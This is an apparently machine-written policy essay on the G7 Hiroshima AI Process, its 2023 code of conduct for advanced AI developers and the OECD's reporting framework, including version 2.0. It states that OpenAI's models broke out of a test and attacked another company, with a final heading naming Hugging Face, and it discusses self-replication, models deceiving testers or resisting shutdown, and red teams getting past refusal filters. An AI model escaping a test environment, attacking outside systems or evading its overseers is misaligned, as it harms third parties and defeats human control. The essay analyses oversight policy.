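# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process as common ground between the United States and the European Union on frontier AI risk

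## What the Hiroshima AI Process is and why risk tolerance matters to it

The Hiroshima AI Process is an initiative on the most advanced artificial intelligence systems by the Group of Seven (G7), an informal group of rich democracies. The G7 leaders launched it in May 2023 at their summit in Hiroshima, during Japan's presidency. By the end of that year, the members had agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop such systems. Since 2025, developers have published their own accounts of how they apply the code. The United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, and the European Union, which regulates AI by statute, both approved the 2023 texts. China does not belong to the G7 and had no part in them.

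### How the G7 decides

The G7 countries are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union has taken part in their meetings since 1977. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G7*, the group operates by consensus and has neither a treaty nor a permanent secretariat. The French foreign ministry's *France's action in the G7* adds that it has no legal existence and no official members. The G7 therefore cannot pass a law, and nobody can take a government to court for ignoring a G7 promise. A government that wants to enforce a G7 agreement must do so through its own legislation.

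Consensus also means that the members do not vote. One firm objection is enough to keep a sentence out of a common text, even if the other six members support it. The agreed text therefore usually contains only what the most reluctant government will accept.

The G7 presidency passes to a different country each year, and the EU is not in the rotation. The presiding country sets the year's priorities, hosts the leaders' summit and organises the ministers' meetings, which gives it a good deal of influence over any subject that someone has to put on the agenda. France holds the presidency in 2026. The United States takes over in 2027, as La Nouvelle Tribune noted in *Ormuz, Ukraine, ONU, IA* (2026), and the United Kingdom follows.

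G7 meetings can end in a joint declaration, which every member has approved, or in a chair's statement, which the presidency issues on its own authority and which does not bind the others. Titles vary (communiqué, leaders' statement, chair's summary), so a document's status is best judged by who approved it. *G7/8 Documents by Type, 1975–2024* (Warren and Koch, 2025) makes the same distinction for leaders' summits. It defines a communiqué as any document that all the leaders negotiated and agreed on by consensus, and a chair's summary as one in which the host may express views that some participants did not share.

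Two texts from the autumn of 2026 show the difference between a joint G7 declaration and a statement by its presidency. France Diplomatie's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris* (2026) opens with "We, the G7 Foreign Ministers", followed by the names of all seven countries and the EU's High Representative. Three weeks earlier, on 20 October, the G7's digital ministers had met online to discuss the safety of frontier AI, but the meeting produced only a statement by the French presidency. *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (UA.News, 2026), relaying a report by Politico Europe, stressed that this was not a joint statement approved by all participants. According to a Japanese news report, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), the statement says that the French presidency recognised the risks of frontier AI as inherently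 global. Quoting that line as the G7's position would therefore attribute to the United States a view it has not formally endorsed.

A chair's statement still has some value. BloombergQuint's *A Guide to the G-7 Communique* (2018) describes it as the fallback for a summit that cannot reach unity. According to the guide, the chair can choose what to include and, more importantly, what to leave out, and some semblance of harmony can still pass for success. The guide treats a summary that other leaders dispute in public as a worse outcome.

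A chair's statement is a sign of disagreement mainly when it replaces the usual joint declaration. Warren and Koch count 232 agreed documents and 22 chair's summaries at leaders' summits from 1975 to 2024, and many summits produced both. At Gleneagles in 2005, for example, the leaders agreed on 13 texts and the British chair also issued a summary.

The G7's recent move away from a single long communiqué also makes it harder to find a government's position on AI. Before the Evian summit in June 2026, *G7 Seen Skipping Joint Communique at June Summit*, a report on the news site Nippon.com, quoted a source in the negotiations as saying that the members were not preparing a comprehensive leaders' declaration, for the second year running. They planned separate documents on single areas instead. A text on critical minerals that leaves out AI is not evidence of a government's position on AI, so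 the evidence on American support has to come from the texts that deal with AI, most of which ministers issue.

### From Hiroshima to version 2.0

The G7 had addressed AI before 2023. Warren and Koch's list includes a "Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence" from the 2018 Charlevoix summit in Canada. By 2023, general-purpose systems that anybody could use had arrived. *Hiroshima AI Process* (Government of Japan, 2024) dates the launch of the process to May 2023 and gives its aim as international rules that would make the most of AI's opportunities while reducing the risks from advanced systems.

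The main texts followed within seven months. In their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), issued on 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders welcomed the guiding principles and the code of conduct, which lists eleven actions, and called on developers to commit to applying the code. They also told their ministers to complete the Comprehensive Policy Framework, which combines the principles and the code with plans for joint projects, by the end of the year. The digital ministers endorsed the framework on 1 December, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa record in *Enhancements and Next Steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

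Italy held the G7 presidency in 2024 and turned to whether organisations were following the code. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7's digital working group called on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to find ways to monitor how organisations apply it. The OECD is an intergovernmental body in Paris that collects data and drafts policy standards for its member states, which include all seven G7 countries. It piloted a questionnaire that year. The Friends Group, made up of countries that have declared support for the spirit of the process, also started in May 2024.

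The questionnaire became the reporting framework, which the OECD opened on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. President Trump had returned to office 18 days earlier, so the code and the pilot date from the Biden administration, and all the published reports came after it. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. The United States will hold the G7 presidency in 2027.

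The G7 has no secretariat of its own, and the OECD has filled that role throughout the Hiroshima Process. The leaders named it as a partner in their statement of October 2023. In the code, the members promised to develop monitoring tools in consultation with it, and it now receives and publishes developers' reports. When G7 ministers (2025) met in Montreal that December, they welcomed the OECD as their "knowledge partner". Its staff stay in place when the presidency changes each January, so the reporting can carry on even in a year when the chair takes little interest. But the commitments belong to the governments, so although the OECD can improve the questionnaire, it cannot make the code stricter on its own authority.

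### Frontier AI, risk tolerance and capability thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now. The 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct uses the term "advanced AI systems" instead. The code, reproduced in *Documents of Achievement* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, is for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI. It sets no test for which systems qualify, such as an amount of computing power or a benchmark score. This keeps the code from going out of date, but it also leaves each developer to judge whether the code applies to it.

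Risk tolerance is the level of risk that a body is ready to accept, based on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Suppose a dam stands above a town and its collapse would kill 1,000 people. No engineer can promise that it will never collapse, so the authority that licenses it has to decide what chance of collapse to accept. If it accepts 1 in 10,000 a year, its risk tolerance is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a collapse that kills 1,000 people.

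A risk tolerance needs to state both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, because the average alone leaves out what most people want to know. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of killing 1,000 people averages 0.1 deaths a year, and so does a machine at a power station that kills one worker every ten years. An authority might well license the machine and forbid the other hazard, because losing a whole town at once is a different kind of event.

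A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which the developer must have particular safeguards in place. One such level might be the ability to guide a person without scientific training through making a biological weapon. Dam operators follow a similar rule when they open the gates once the water reaches a set mark. Developers and governments often use thresholds in place of an estimated probability of harm. This is reasonable because they can test, at least roughly, what a model is able to do, while nobody has the records needed to work out how often an AI catastrophe occurs.

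Still, somebody chose the height of the mark. Setting it a metre lower makes a collapse less likely but wastes water that could have generated electricity. Whoever weighed those effects was applying a risk tolerance, even if no one wrote the number down. The same is true for AI, where the safeguards matter as much as the threshold. Two governments could adopt the same threshold for help with biological weapons but accept quite different risks because they require different precautions above it.

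Under the G7's code of conduct, developers should test and adjust their systems so that they "do not pose unreasonable risks", and systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights" are not acceptable. Both phrases presuppose a limit, but the members attached no probability to either one and named no body to decide when a risk is unreasonable. They also wrote that "different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches" to carrying out the code's actions. This latitude probably made the code easier to agree on in 2023, because a government could sign without deciding how much risk it would accept or learning that its partners would accept more.

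### Why one country's limit matters to the others

If the dam and the town are in different countries, the upstream country sets the risk tolerance and sells the electricity, while the people downstream who would drown if the dam failed have no say in its licence.

Frontier AI has much the same structure. A company can train a model in one country and offer it over the internet almost everywhere. If someone uses it to write malicious software or develop a pathogen, the harm can reach countries other than the company's or the user's. According to 春夏冬, the French chair's statement of October 2026 covers this kind of misuse, in cyber operations and in chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It also covers unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. A system that had copied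 itself onto servers abroad would be a problem for the governments there, whatever the rules in its country of origin. The 2023 code already listed self-replicating models among the risks to test for.

If ten dams stand on ten rivers that all run down to the same town, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing in a given year, the town faces a chance of about 1 in 1,000 a year that at least one will collapse. If one upstream country allows its dam a 1 in 100 chance instead, the combined chance rises to roughly 1 in 92, and nearly all of it comes from that dam. Nobody can supply real figures like these for AI developers, but the same reasoning applies. People bear the sum of the risks that everyone else has accepted, and the most permissive choice can make up most of the total.

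Washington's position carries so much weight because, if most frontier developers are American, a sound American limit would protect people everywhere. That weakens the case for a G7 agreement, but without one, Europeans and Japanese would depend on a limit that they had no part in setting and that a new administration could drop.

AI's benefits also cross borders. The same chair's statement opens with AI's potential benefits for productivity, public services, science and medicine, and a country that insisted on a very low tolerance for risk might delay a treatment that patients elsewhere would have wanted. The governments would therefore have to agree on how much danger to accept for how much benefit, rather than simply adopt the strictest limit any member proposes, and their voters may disagree.

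The G7 is an obvious place to look for such a limit, since it already has a text on advanced AI that both the United States and the European Union have approved. Whether it could set one depends on whether the American backing of 2023 has survived the change of administration in January 2025, and whether a process based on consensus and voluntary reporting could support an agreement on how much frontier AI risk is tolerable.

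## What the principles and the code ask of developers

Between October and December 2023, the G7 issued three texts on advanced AI with the same eleven headings. They address different audiences at different levels of detail, and only the code of conduct is detailed enough to show what a careful developer would do.

### Three texts, eleven headings

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, published on 30 October 2023, lists eleven principles with a short explanation of each. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published the same day, turns them into eleven actions and adds detail to most. On security, for example, the principles have one sentence on protecting such things as model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run.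 The code has three paragraphs, which include limits on access to the weights and a programme to detect insiders who might steal them.

On 1 December the ministers added the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*. An AI actor is anyone involved with an AI system, from design to everyday use. The first eleven principles apply to all AI actors "when and as relevant and appropriate", though the ministers recognised that only developers can carry out some elements. The twelfth covers responsible use: actors should improve their own understanding of AI, including how it can spread disinformation, and share information about new risks. In an accompanying statement, the G7 ministers (2023) encouraged everyone to follow the principles but called on developers in particular to commit to the code. They added that users of open-source advanced AI are not exempt from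 the principles that concern them. A hospital that runs a chatbot would therefore look to the twelve principles, while the company that trained the underlying model would look to the code.

The code is voluntary, but its wording is firmer in some places than in others. Most sentences set out what organisations "should" do. In a few, organisations "commit" to something, such as investing in safety research. Elsewhere, the G7 members only encourage organisations to consider a measure. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where feasible" weaken many of the firmer sentences. A voluntary code can still have legal effects. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that companies can refer to such a code in their contracts and that it can play a part in decisions on liability.

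The table sorts the eleven actions by purpose, since their numbering does not.

| Purpose | Actions, with their numbers in the code |
|---|---|
| Finding and reducing danger | Test for risks and reduce them throughout a system's life (1); watch for flaws and misuse after release (2) |
| Informing others | Publish capabilities and limitations (3); share safety information and report incidents (4) |
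| Control inside the company | Adopt and disclose risk management policies (5); protect models and data from theft (6) |
| Content and data | Help users to recognise AI-generated content (7); manage training data and protect privacy and intellectual property (11) |
| Wider aims | Give priority to safety research (8); build systems for problems such as climate change and disease (9); advance international technical standards (10) |

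The actions on content, data and wider aims are less directly related to catastrophic risk. Developers should, where technically feasible, mark AI-generated content so that people can trace it to a model, though not necessarily to a user. They should also apply AI to global problems in support of the United Nations' development goals. The action on technical standards could matter more, because it covers testing methods, and companies' results are hard to compare if each designs its own test.

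The action on data originally went further. The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, from October 2023, called for developers to apply safeguards, particularly before and during training, to data "which could result in harmful model capabilities". Keeping papers on dangerous viruses out of training data would be one such safeguard. The final texts keep privacy and intellectual property and add bias, but they drop this phrase and remove the word "audits" from the heading. A developer could still count such filtering as reducing risk under action 1, but nothing in the code now suggests it.

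### Testing before and after release

Action 1 is the most important of the eleven for frontier risk. Developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using independent external tests as well as their own. One method the code names is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system do something harmful. The tests should take place in secure environments and at several checkpoints, particularly before release. The earlier checkpoints matter because even an unreleased model can be dangerous. Someone could steal it, or it could attack an outside computer during a test if it had the skill and a network connection.

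The code has no rule on who chooses independent testers, how much access they get or who sees their results. One developer could give an outside laboratory six weeks with the full model, including a version without safety filters, and let it publish whatever it finds. Another could give a consultant two days with the finished product under a confidentiality agreement. Both could claim to have used independent external testing. If the tester finds something alarming, the developer should apply "appropriate mitigation", but the tester has no power to hold back the release.

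Common tests would narrow the gap between those two developers. Jiji Press, in *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*, reported in October 2026 that the G7's digital ministers had agreed to consider introducing common methods for assessing AI risks. That is modest progress for three years. The only text from the meeting was a statement by the French chair.

After release, under action 2, developers should monitor their systems for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and act on what they find. The members also encourage them to consider letting users and outside researchers report flaws, for instance in return for a bounty, and to keep records of reported incidents. The code does not distinguish between models that customers reach through the company's own servers and models whose weights are published, though these measures work best for the first kind. On its own servers,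 a company can look for signs of misuse and tighten the safeguards quickly. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run a private copy that the company cannot monitor or recall.

### Reports, policies and security

Under the code, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The report should include details of their safety and security evaluations, the system's main limitations, and the results of red-teaming on its "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". Somebody in the company evidently has to decide whether a model is fit to move on, but the G7 members did not ask developers to report the standard the model had to meet. A model that a company uses only internally probably needs no report, because the code ties the reports to releases.

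Action 4 covers information sharing among companies and with governments, researchers and civil society, including evaluation reports and information on security risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The heading mentions incident reporting, but the text below it does not define an incident, name an office to receive reports or set a deadline. A company that discovered someone had copied its weights could wait six months to disclose the theft without clearly breaching the code. According to Jiji Press, the ministers were still discussing in October 2026 how to ensure rapid reporting after cyberattacks that involve advanced AI.

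Developers should also adopt and disclose policies for managing risk, update them regularly and train their staff to follow them. Publishing a policy can constrain a company, because employees, journalists and regulators can notice if it releases a model above a capability threshold it promised not to exceed. But the members did not ask for thresholds, or for an explanation of what would make a company stop. A policy that describes a review committee and how often it meets would fit action 5 as well as one that sets thresholds.

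The code's instructions on security are among its most concrete, and for good reason, since a thief who has the weights can retrain a model to ignore its safeguards. It asks developers to keep the weights in a secure environment with limited access and to review their defences regularly. It also asks that their programme for detecting insider threats be consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. An outsider could check whether a developer meets this standard, which is not possible for most of the code. But the standard ties security to a model's value to its owner, so a company might sensibly spend less on guarding an old model that earns little, even if that model could help a thief make a weapon.

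### The seven risks under action 1

The code's list of risks has no counterpart in the principles. When they design their tests, developers commit to devote attention, "as appropriate", to the following:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a system that makes it easier for people, including non-state actors, to develop, acquire or use a weapon;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software;
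- risks to health and safety, including from systems that can control physical equipment and interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves ("self-replicating") or train other models;
- societal risks, such as harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
- an event that sets off a chain reaction of harm affecting "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

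The members wrote of lower "barriers to entry" for weapons, but the code does not set a baseline for comparison, so a developer has to choose one. A model may add a good deal to what a beginner can find with a search engine but nothing to what a trained biologist already knows.

Cyber capability is the only item with an explicit exception. The members noted that it could be useful for defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system". A tool that finds software vulnerabilities helps both the people who patch them and the people who exploit them, so a flat ban would also have hindered defenders. The members made no such exception for biology, although vaccine research raises much the same difficulty.

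Self-replication is the item on the list closest to loss of control. The list does not mention models that deceive their testers or resist being shut down. Either behavior might count among the "unintended capabilities" that developers should share information about under action 4, but a company could follow every item on the list without testing for either one.

The chain-reaction item is the closest the code comes to a scale of severity. Oddly, the scale ends at a city, a field of activity or a community, although an epidemic could spread much further. The item can't sensibly be read as excluding larger disasters, but neither it nor anything else on the list sets a level of harm at which a developer should stop. The code asks developers to pay attention to all the listed risks and work with others to reduce them, and it makes no distinction in this between harmful bias and nuclear weapons.

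### The "not acceptable" passage

One sentence in the code comes close to a prohibition. Under it, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that damage democratic values, are particularly harmful to people or communities, help terrorists, encourage crime, or "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, and are thus not acceptable".

The sentence went through several wordings in October 2023. The G7 draft on the Japanese Cabinet Office's website ruled out systems "that violate human rights". The G7's *International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), another draft from that month, refers to systems "used to commit human rights violations or abuses". The final sentence uses neither phrase, although it mentions risks to human rights. The final texts also rule out certain ways of developing and deploying systems,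 rather than the systems themselves, as the Cabinet Office draft did. This makes it easier for a company with a dangerous model to argue that it can go ahead if it adds safeguards or restricts its customers.

Even the two texts of 30 October differ: the prohibition in the G7 principles covers systems that "enable" criminal misuse, while the one in the code covers systems that "promote" it. Almost any general-purpose model enables some crime, since it can write a fraudulent email, but few companies promote crime. Developers who sign up to the code therefore accept the weaker prohibition.

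The sentence is a weak limit on risk because it does not specify how likely or severe a risk must be, or who judges it. Each developer assesses its own risk and faces no consequence under the code for getting the assessment wrong.

It is also unclear which risk the developer should assess. A company might assess the model without its safeguards, or assess only the residual risk that remains with them in place. It might also count only marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds to that from models already on the market. These approaches can give very different results for the same model.

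The sentence also fits awkwardly with action 1, which is meant to keep systems from posing "unreasonable" risks. "Unreasonable" suggests weighing risks against benefits, as people do when they accept the risks of surgery because the alternative is worse, while "substantial" does not. A model that might help to cure cancer and might also help someone to start an epidemic could pose a risk that is substantial but, in its developer's view, reasonable. The code has no rule on which standard prevails.

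The sentence still places some limits on developers. It applies to development as well as deployment, so a company cannot excuse a dangerous project by promising never to sell the result. If a company's own tests showed that its model could guide beginners through every stage of making a weapon, and the company released it without safeguards, it could not plausibly claim to have followed the code. Less extreme cases are more likely and harder to judge.

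### One model and two decisions

Alder and Birch are two invented companies that have trained models with identical abilities. Their biologists divide the making of a dangerous pathogen into ten stages. Beginners can write a sound plan for three stages with a search engine and for six with either model. The other four depend on laboratory skills that the models cannot teach. Each company has added a filter that refuses requests for such help, and an outside red team gets past each filter in 2 per cent of attempts.

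Alder releases its model. A beginner would still have to get through four stages to make a weapon, the filter stops 98 per cent of attempts, and medical researchers gain a useful assistant. Alder monitors how people use the model and publishes its test results. It concludes that the remaining risk is neither unreasonable nor substantial.

Birch is withholding its model because it concludes that the risk is substantial. It reasons that a terrorist can try more than once, and that 50 attempts, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of success, give about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. The model has doubled the number of stages that a beginner can plan, which lowers the barrier to a biological weapon, and an epidemic could kill people far beyond one city.

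Both companies have run tests, brought in outsiders and followed a published policy, and each can cite the code to support its decision. They also agree on the facts. Alder would accept the 64 per cent figure but answer that a partial plan is far from an epidemic and that its monitoring would probably catch someone who tried 50 times. Even if an independent expert estimated how much a release adds to the yearly chance of an outbreak, and both companies accepted the estimate, they could still disagree, because the code contains no figure to compare it with.

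Birch's caution also does little to improve safety, since the terrorist can use Alder's model. With that model already on sale, Birch may decide that its own would add almost nothing to the danger. If it counts only marginal risk, it can release the model and still claim to follow the code. Governments have similar latitude. A government that wanted Alder to wait and one that was content with the release could both rely on the clause that lets jurisdictions take their own approaches.

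### Proposals for a more precise code

Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who work at two Japanese universities, compared the code with the laws and policies of the G7 members. They found a large overlap but concluded that the code's "lack of specificity" limits its practical use. They propose a second version with a glossary and criteria for deciding which systems count as advanced, such as computing power or dataset size. It would sort systems into risk categories, perhaps modelled on those in the EU's AI Act, and set common formats for transparency and incident reports. They also suggest certification for high-risk systems, repeated audits and better ways for injured people to obtain redress, possibly by shifting the burden of proof away from the victim.

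Common definitions and formats would make Alder's and Birch's reports easier to compare, but they would not settle whether either company should release its model. Certification would go further, because a certifier has to pass or fail a model, which requires applying some risk tolerance. The article leaves the pass mark for the G7 to decide. It also suggests adding a list of typical AI risks to the code. Its examples are mostly everyday risks, such as false answers, deepfakes, copyright infringement and job losses, and do not include loss of control.

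Habuka and Socol de la Osa write that the risk management actions are meant to reduce risks to a level that "relevant stakeholders deem acceptable". For Alder, those stakeholders could be its shareholders, its customers or the people who would catch the disease. These groups would probably choose different levels, and the code does not identify whose view should count.

A defender of the code could reply that more precision would have prevented any agreement. In 2023 the EU was preparing a binding AI law, while the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from companies. G7 ministers acknowledged that December that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". One side might well have been unable to accept a definition of unacceptable risk that suited the other. Habuka and Socol de la Osa also see some merit in loose wording. They think the open definition of advanced AI probably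 reflects a wish to keep up with the technology, and that the code can serve as common guidance for countries with very different laws.

The October drafts give this reply some support, since the phrases on human rights violations and harmful capabilities disappeared before the members approved the final text. The drafts do not show who objected or why. But the governments did agree on details elsewhere, such as the contents of a transparency report and the protection of model weights. They were fairly precise about what developers should examine and protect but vague about how much danger is too much, so their agreement on procedures is only weak evidence that they could agree on how much risk is acceptable.

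### The promised revision

The members asked developers to follow the code while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. They called it a "living document" and promised to review and update it "as necessary". The ministers repeated that promise on 1 December 2023. They set no date for a review and named no event that would trigger one.

The G7 does not appear to have revised the code since October 2023. Ministers recommitted themselves to the existing principles and code in the G7's *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, adopted under Italy's presidency in 2024. In February 2026, the official documents page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications still had the 2023 wording, including the promise to update it. In August 2026, the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced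 AI Systems* (2023) still presented the code of 30 October 2023.

The questionnaire on which developers report has changed. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), the OECD announced a pilot for revising it at a Friends Group meeting in Tokyo in March 2026. Version 2.0 followed in May. The ministry's account of the meeting mentions no plan to revise the code itself.

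## How developers report to the OECD and what is checked

The code leaves each developer to judge its own risks, so outsiders depend on what developers tell them about those judgements. The reporting framework is meant to make that information public. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, filed a report in April 2025. Fifteen months later, its models broke out of a test and attacked another company, so its report is a good one to follow, starting from the blank form.

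### From the form to the website

To report to the OECD, an organisation must be based in a country or territory that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, or that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a set of non-binding principles open to non-members. Eligibility does not depend on an organisation's size or how advanced its systems are, so the OECD's public register includes a report from Fayston Preparatory School in Korea as well as reports from Anthropic and Microsoft.

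Reporting takes little work for a large company. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP is the Hiroshima AI Process) estimated three to four hours for version 1. Staff could share a Word copy across departments before submitting the answers online. The OECD told them to leave out confidential and proprietary data, which is reasonable for a public document but excludes much of what an outsider would need to check the answers.

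Version 1 had 39 questions in seven parts, as the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* shows:

1. identifying and evaluating risks;
2. managing risks and securing information;
3. public reporting on advanced systems;
4. governance and incidents;
5. labelling AI-generated content;
6. research on safety and on risks to society;
7. benefits for people and the world.

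Organisations answered most questions in free text. At the end, they ticked a box to confirm that their answers were accurate and truthful "at the time of submission" and to the best of their knowledge. This confirmation does not cover later changes, so it would still be true if a company described its test laboratory correctly in April and removed half the safeguards in May.

The OECD then publishes the report in full. OpenAI's appeared on 15 April 2025. An organisation must complete the questionnaire again at least every 12 months, and the OECD may ask for a complementary submission in between.

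### What version 1 asked about unreasonable risk

The first question in version 1 was how the organisation defines or classifies "different types of risks related to AI, such as unreasonable risks". The phrase "unreasonable risks" comes from the code, but the OECD used it only as an example, so a developer could list its categories of risk without explaining what would make a risk unreasonable. Version 1 had no question on capability thresholds, the probability of harm or what would make a company stop.

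Anthropic (2025) answered the question with one sentence referring readers to a section of its website. The OECD accepted links as answers. Links spare a company from writing the same thing twice, but the company can later change the linked page without filing a new report.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a much fuller answer. It refers to the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, which has two capability thresholds. OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches "High" or further develops one that reaches "Critical". OpenAI also says it rates risks by likelihood and impact and sorts them into acceptable risks, risks that need mitigation, and unacceptable risks, which are "above tolerance".

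OpenAI told the OECD that it has a risk tolerance, which the question did not require, but did not disclose what the tolerance is. Its answer contains no probability, level of harm or example of a risk that the company had found unacceptable. A reader could not tell from it whether OpenAI would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident or only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

### What changed in May 2026

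The OECD prepared version 2.0 of the framework with an informal task force, then tested it with organisations from seven countries. IT Brief Australia reported that Microsoft contributed to the task force, so at least one company that answers the questions also helped to write them. Such a company knows what its staff can realistically answer, but also has a reason to keep awkward questions out. According to the OECD, governments, academics and civil society also helped develop the framework.

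Much of the revision was for small and medium-sized firms. Respondents now choose one or more roles: model developers, who build and train models; application developers, who turn models into products; and deployers, who put the products to use. All of them receive the same questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which labels each question with the roles it suits. For instance, the OECD recommends the question on sources of training data only to model developers, and the one on telling people that they are dealing with AI to application developers and deployers.

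Tick boxes have replaced a good deal of the free text. In a guide for new participants, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications notes that the sections are the same as before but that some of the questions within them differ. These are the changes that matter most for frontier risk:

| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | How the organisation classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks" | How it defines thresholds for unreasonable risk, or what processes it uses instead |
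| Release | How it tests whether a model is fit to leave development | Who decides on deployment, on what evidence and with what safeguards |
| Secure testing | When and how it tests in secure environments, "if at all" | Which of 15 listed measures it uses, such as cutting off outside networks |
| Agents | No separate question | Which controls it applies to them |

Agents are AI systems that plan and act with some independence, for example by running programs or sending messages. The OECD now asks developers whether they limit what an agent can do, require human approval for sensitive actions, monitor its behavior and log what it does. It also asks whether they assess the risks of several agents interacting. The boxes on controls include "Not currently implemented", which is useful because a company can report a gap without writing a paragraph about it.

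The OECD has replaced its question on severe risk with two. In the first, it still asks how an organisation classifies risks, but it has dropped the words "such as unreasonable risks" and offers a box for capability thresholds that trigger safeguards. In the second, which is new and compulsory, the organisation must explain how it defines "thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, may be considered 'unreasonable'". The G7 did not ask developers for thresholds in its code, so the OECD has gone further than the code it monitors.

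The new wording also clarifies whether developers should judge a model with or without its safeguards, which the code left open. A severe risk is now unreasonable "unless adequately mitigated", so developers should judge the model with its safeguards, though they still decide what mitigation is adequate.

However, an organisation without formal thresholds may answer the question by describing its policies, decision criteria or governance processes instead. The OECD probably included this option for deployers and small firms, since it recommends the question to them too, and a hospital that runs a chatbot, for example, has little need for a threshold for biological weapons. But the OECD did not limit the option to such organisations, so a frontier developer could give a complete answer by writing that a committee of senior staff considers severe risks case by case.

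Even an organisation with thresholds need not estimate how likely a harm is. The OECD suggests two kinds of threshold, one based on a model's capabilities and the other on the severity of harm, including its scale and whether it can be reversed. For capability thresholds, it refers to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Those companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation. The OECD uses a little softer wording, under which the risks "may be considered" unreasonable.

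The new question on release is the best addition. Developers must explain who has the authority to deploy a model, what evidence that person or body needs, who signs off and which safeguards must be in place. Alder and Birch, the two invented companies that reached opposite decisions about the same model, could both have answered version 1 by describing their tests. Under version 2.0 they would also have to describe how they decided, and a reader might begin to see why they differed.

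The OECD also replaced some of the vocabulary. Version 1 had questions on harmful bias, disinformation and the United Nations' development goals, whereas version 2.0 uses the terms "fairness", "information integrity" and "societal or public benefits". The OECD (2026) listed the changes for small firms and agents when it announced the new version, but did not mention these changes in wording.

On severe risk, then, the questions are sharper than before, while the least that a developer can get away with has hardly changed.

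### What the OECD checks

OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible place, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD states in a disclaimer on the register that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the content before publication and that each organisation is solely responsible for what it submits.

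The check for completeness is easy to pass. One question in version 1 was whether the organisation takes part in projects that advance AI safety and tools for evaluating risk. OpenAI answered only by referring to its response to question 5b, which is mostly about marking images, video and audio as AI-generated. OpenAI described its safety research elsewhere in the report, so it was probably not hiding anything, but an organisation that was could answer in the same way.

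The OECD has reserved the right to ask for supporting information that it would not publish. This could let it check a doubtful answer, but the rules do not specify when it would ask or what happens if a company refuses.

Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire appear under the "HAIP Brand", a display of names and logos on the OECD's website. The OECD stresses that the listing neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they comply with the code. It may remove an organisation on any of four grounds:

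- the organisation is not based in an eligible jurisdiction;
- it has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year;
- it does not respond in time to a request for a complementary submission;
- it acted in a way "not in line with its submission", or gave information that it did not believe to be accurate and true.

The OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, on a web page labelled as a pilot for version 2.0, list the same four grounds and the same attestation of accuracy.

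Applying the first three grounds requires little more than checking dates. Only the fourth concerns a company's conduct, and the rules do not name anyone to investigate it, provide a complaints procedure or set a standard of proof. Since the OECD does not assess the substance of reports, it would presumably have to rely on a court, a regulator, a journalist or the company's own admission. Even then, removal is optional, and the company would lose only its place on a web page. The European Union, by contrast, can fine companies that break its AI law.

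The fourth ground also gives companies a reason to be vague, because the more they disclose, the easier it is to show that they departed from their reports. If a developer writes that no model under test can reach the internet, a single escape shows that its conduct didn't match its report. The same escape proves much less if the developer wrote only that it tests models in suitably secure conditions. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a company to disclose little.

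### OpenAI's report and the attack on Hugging Face

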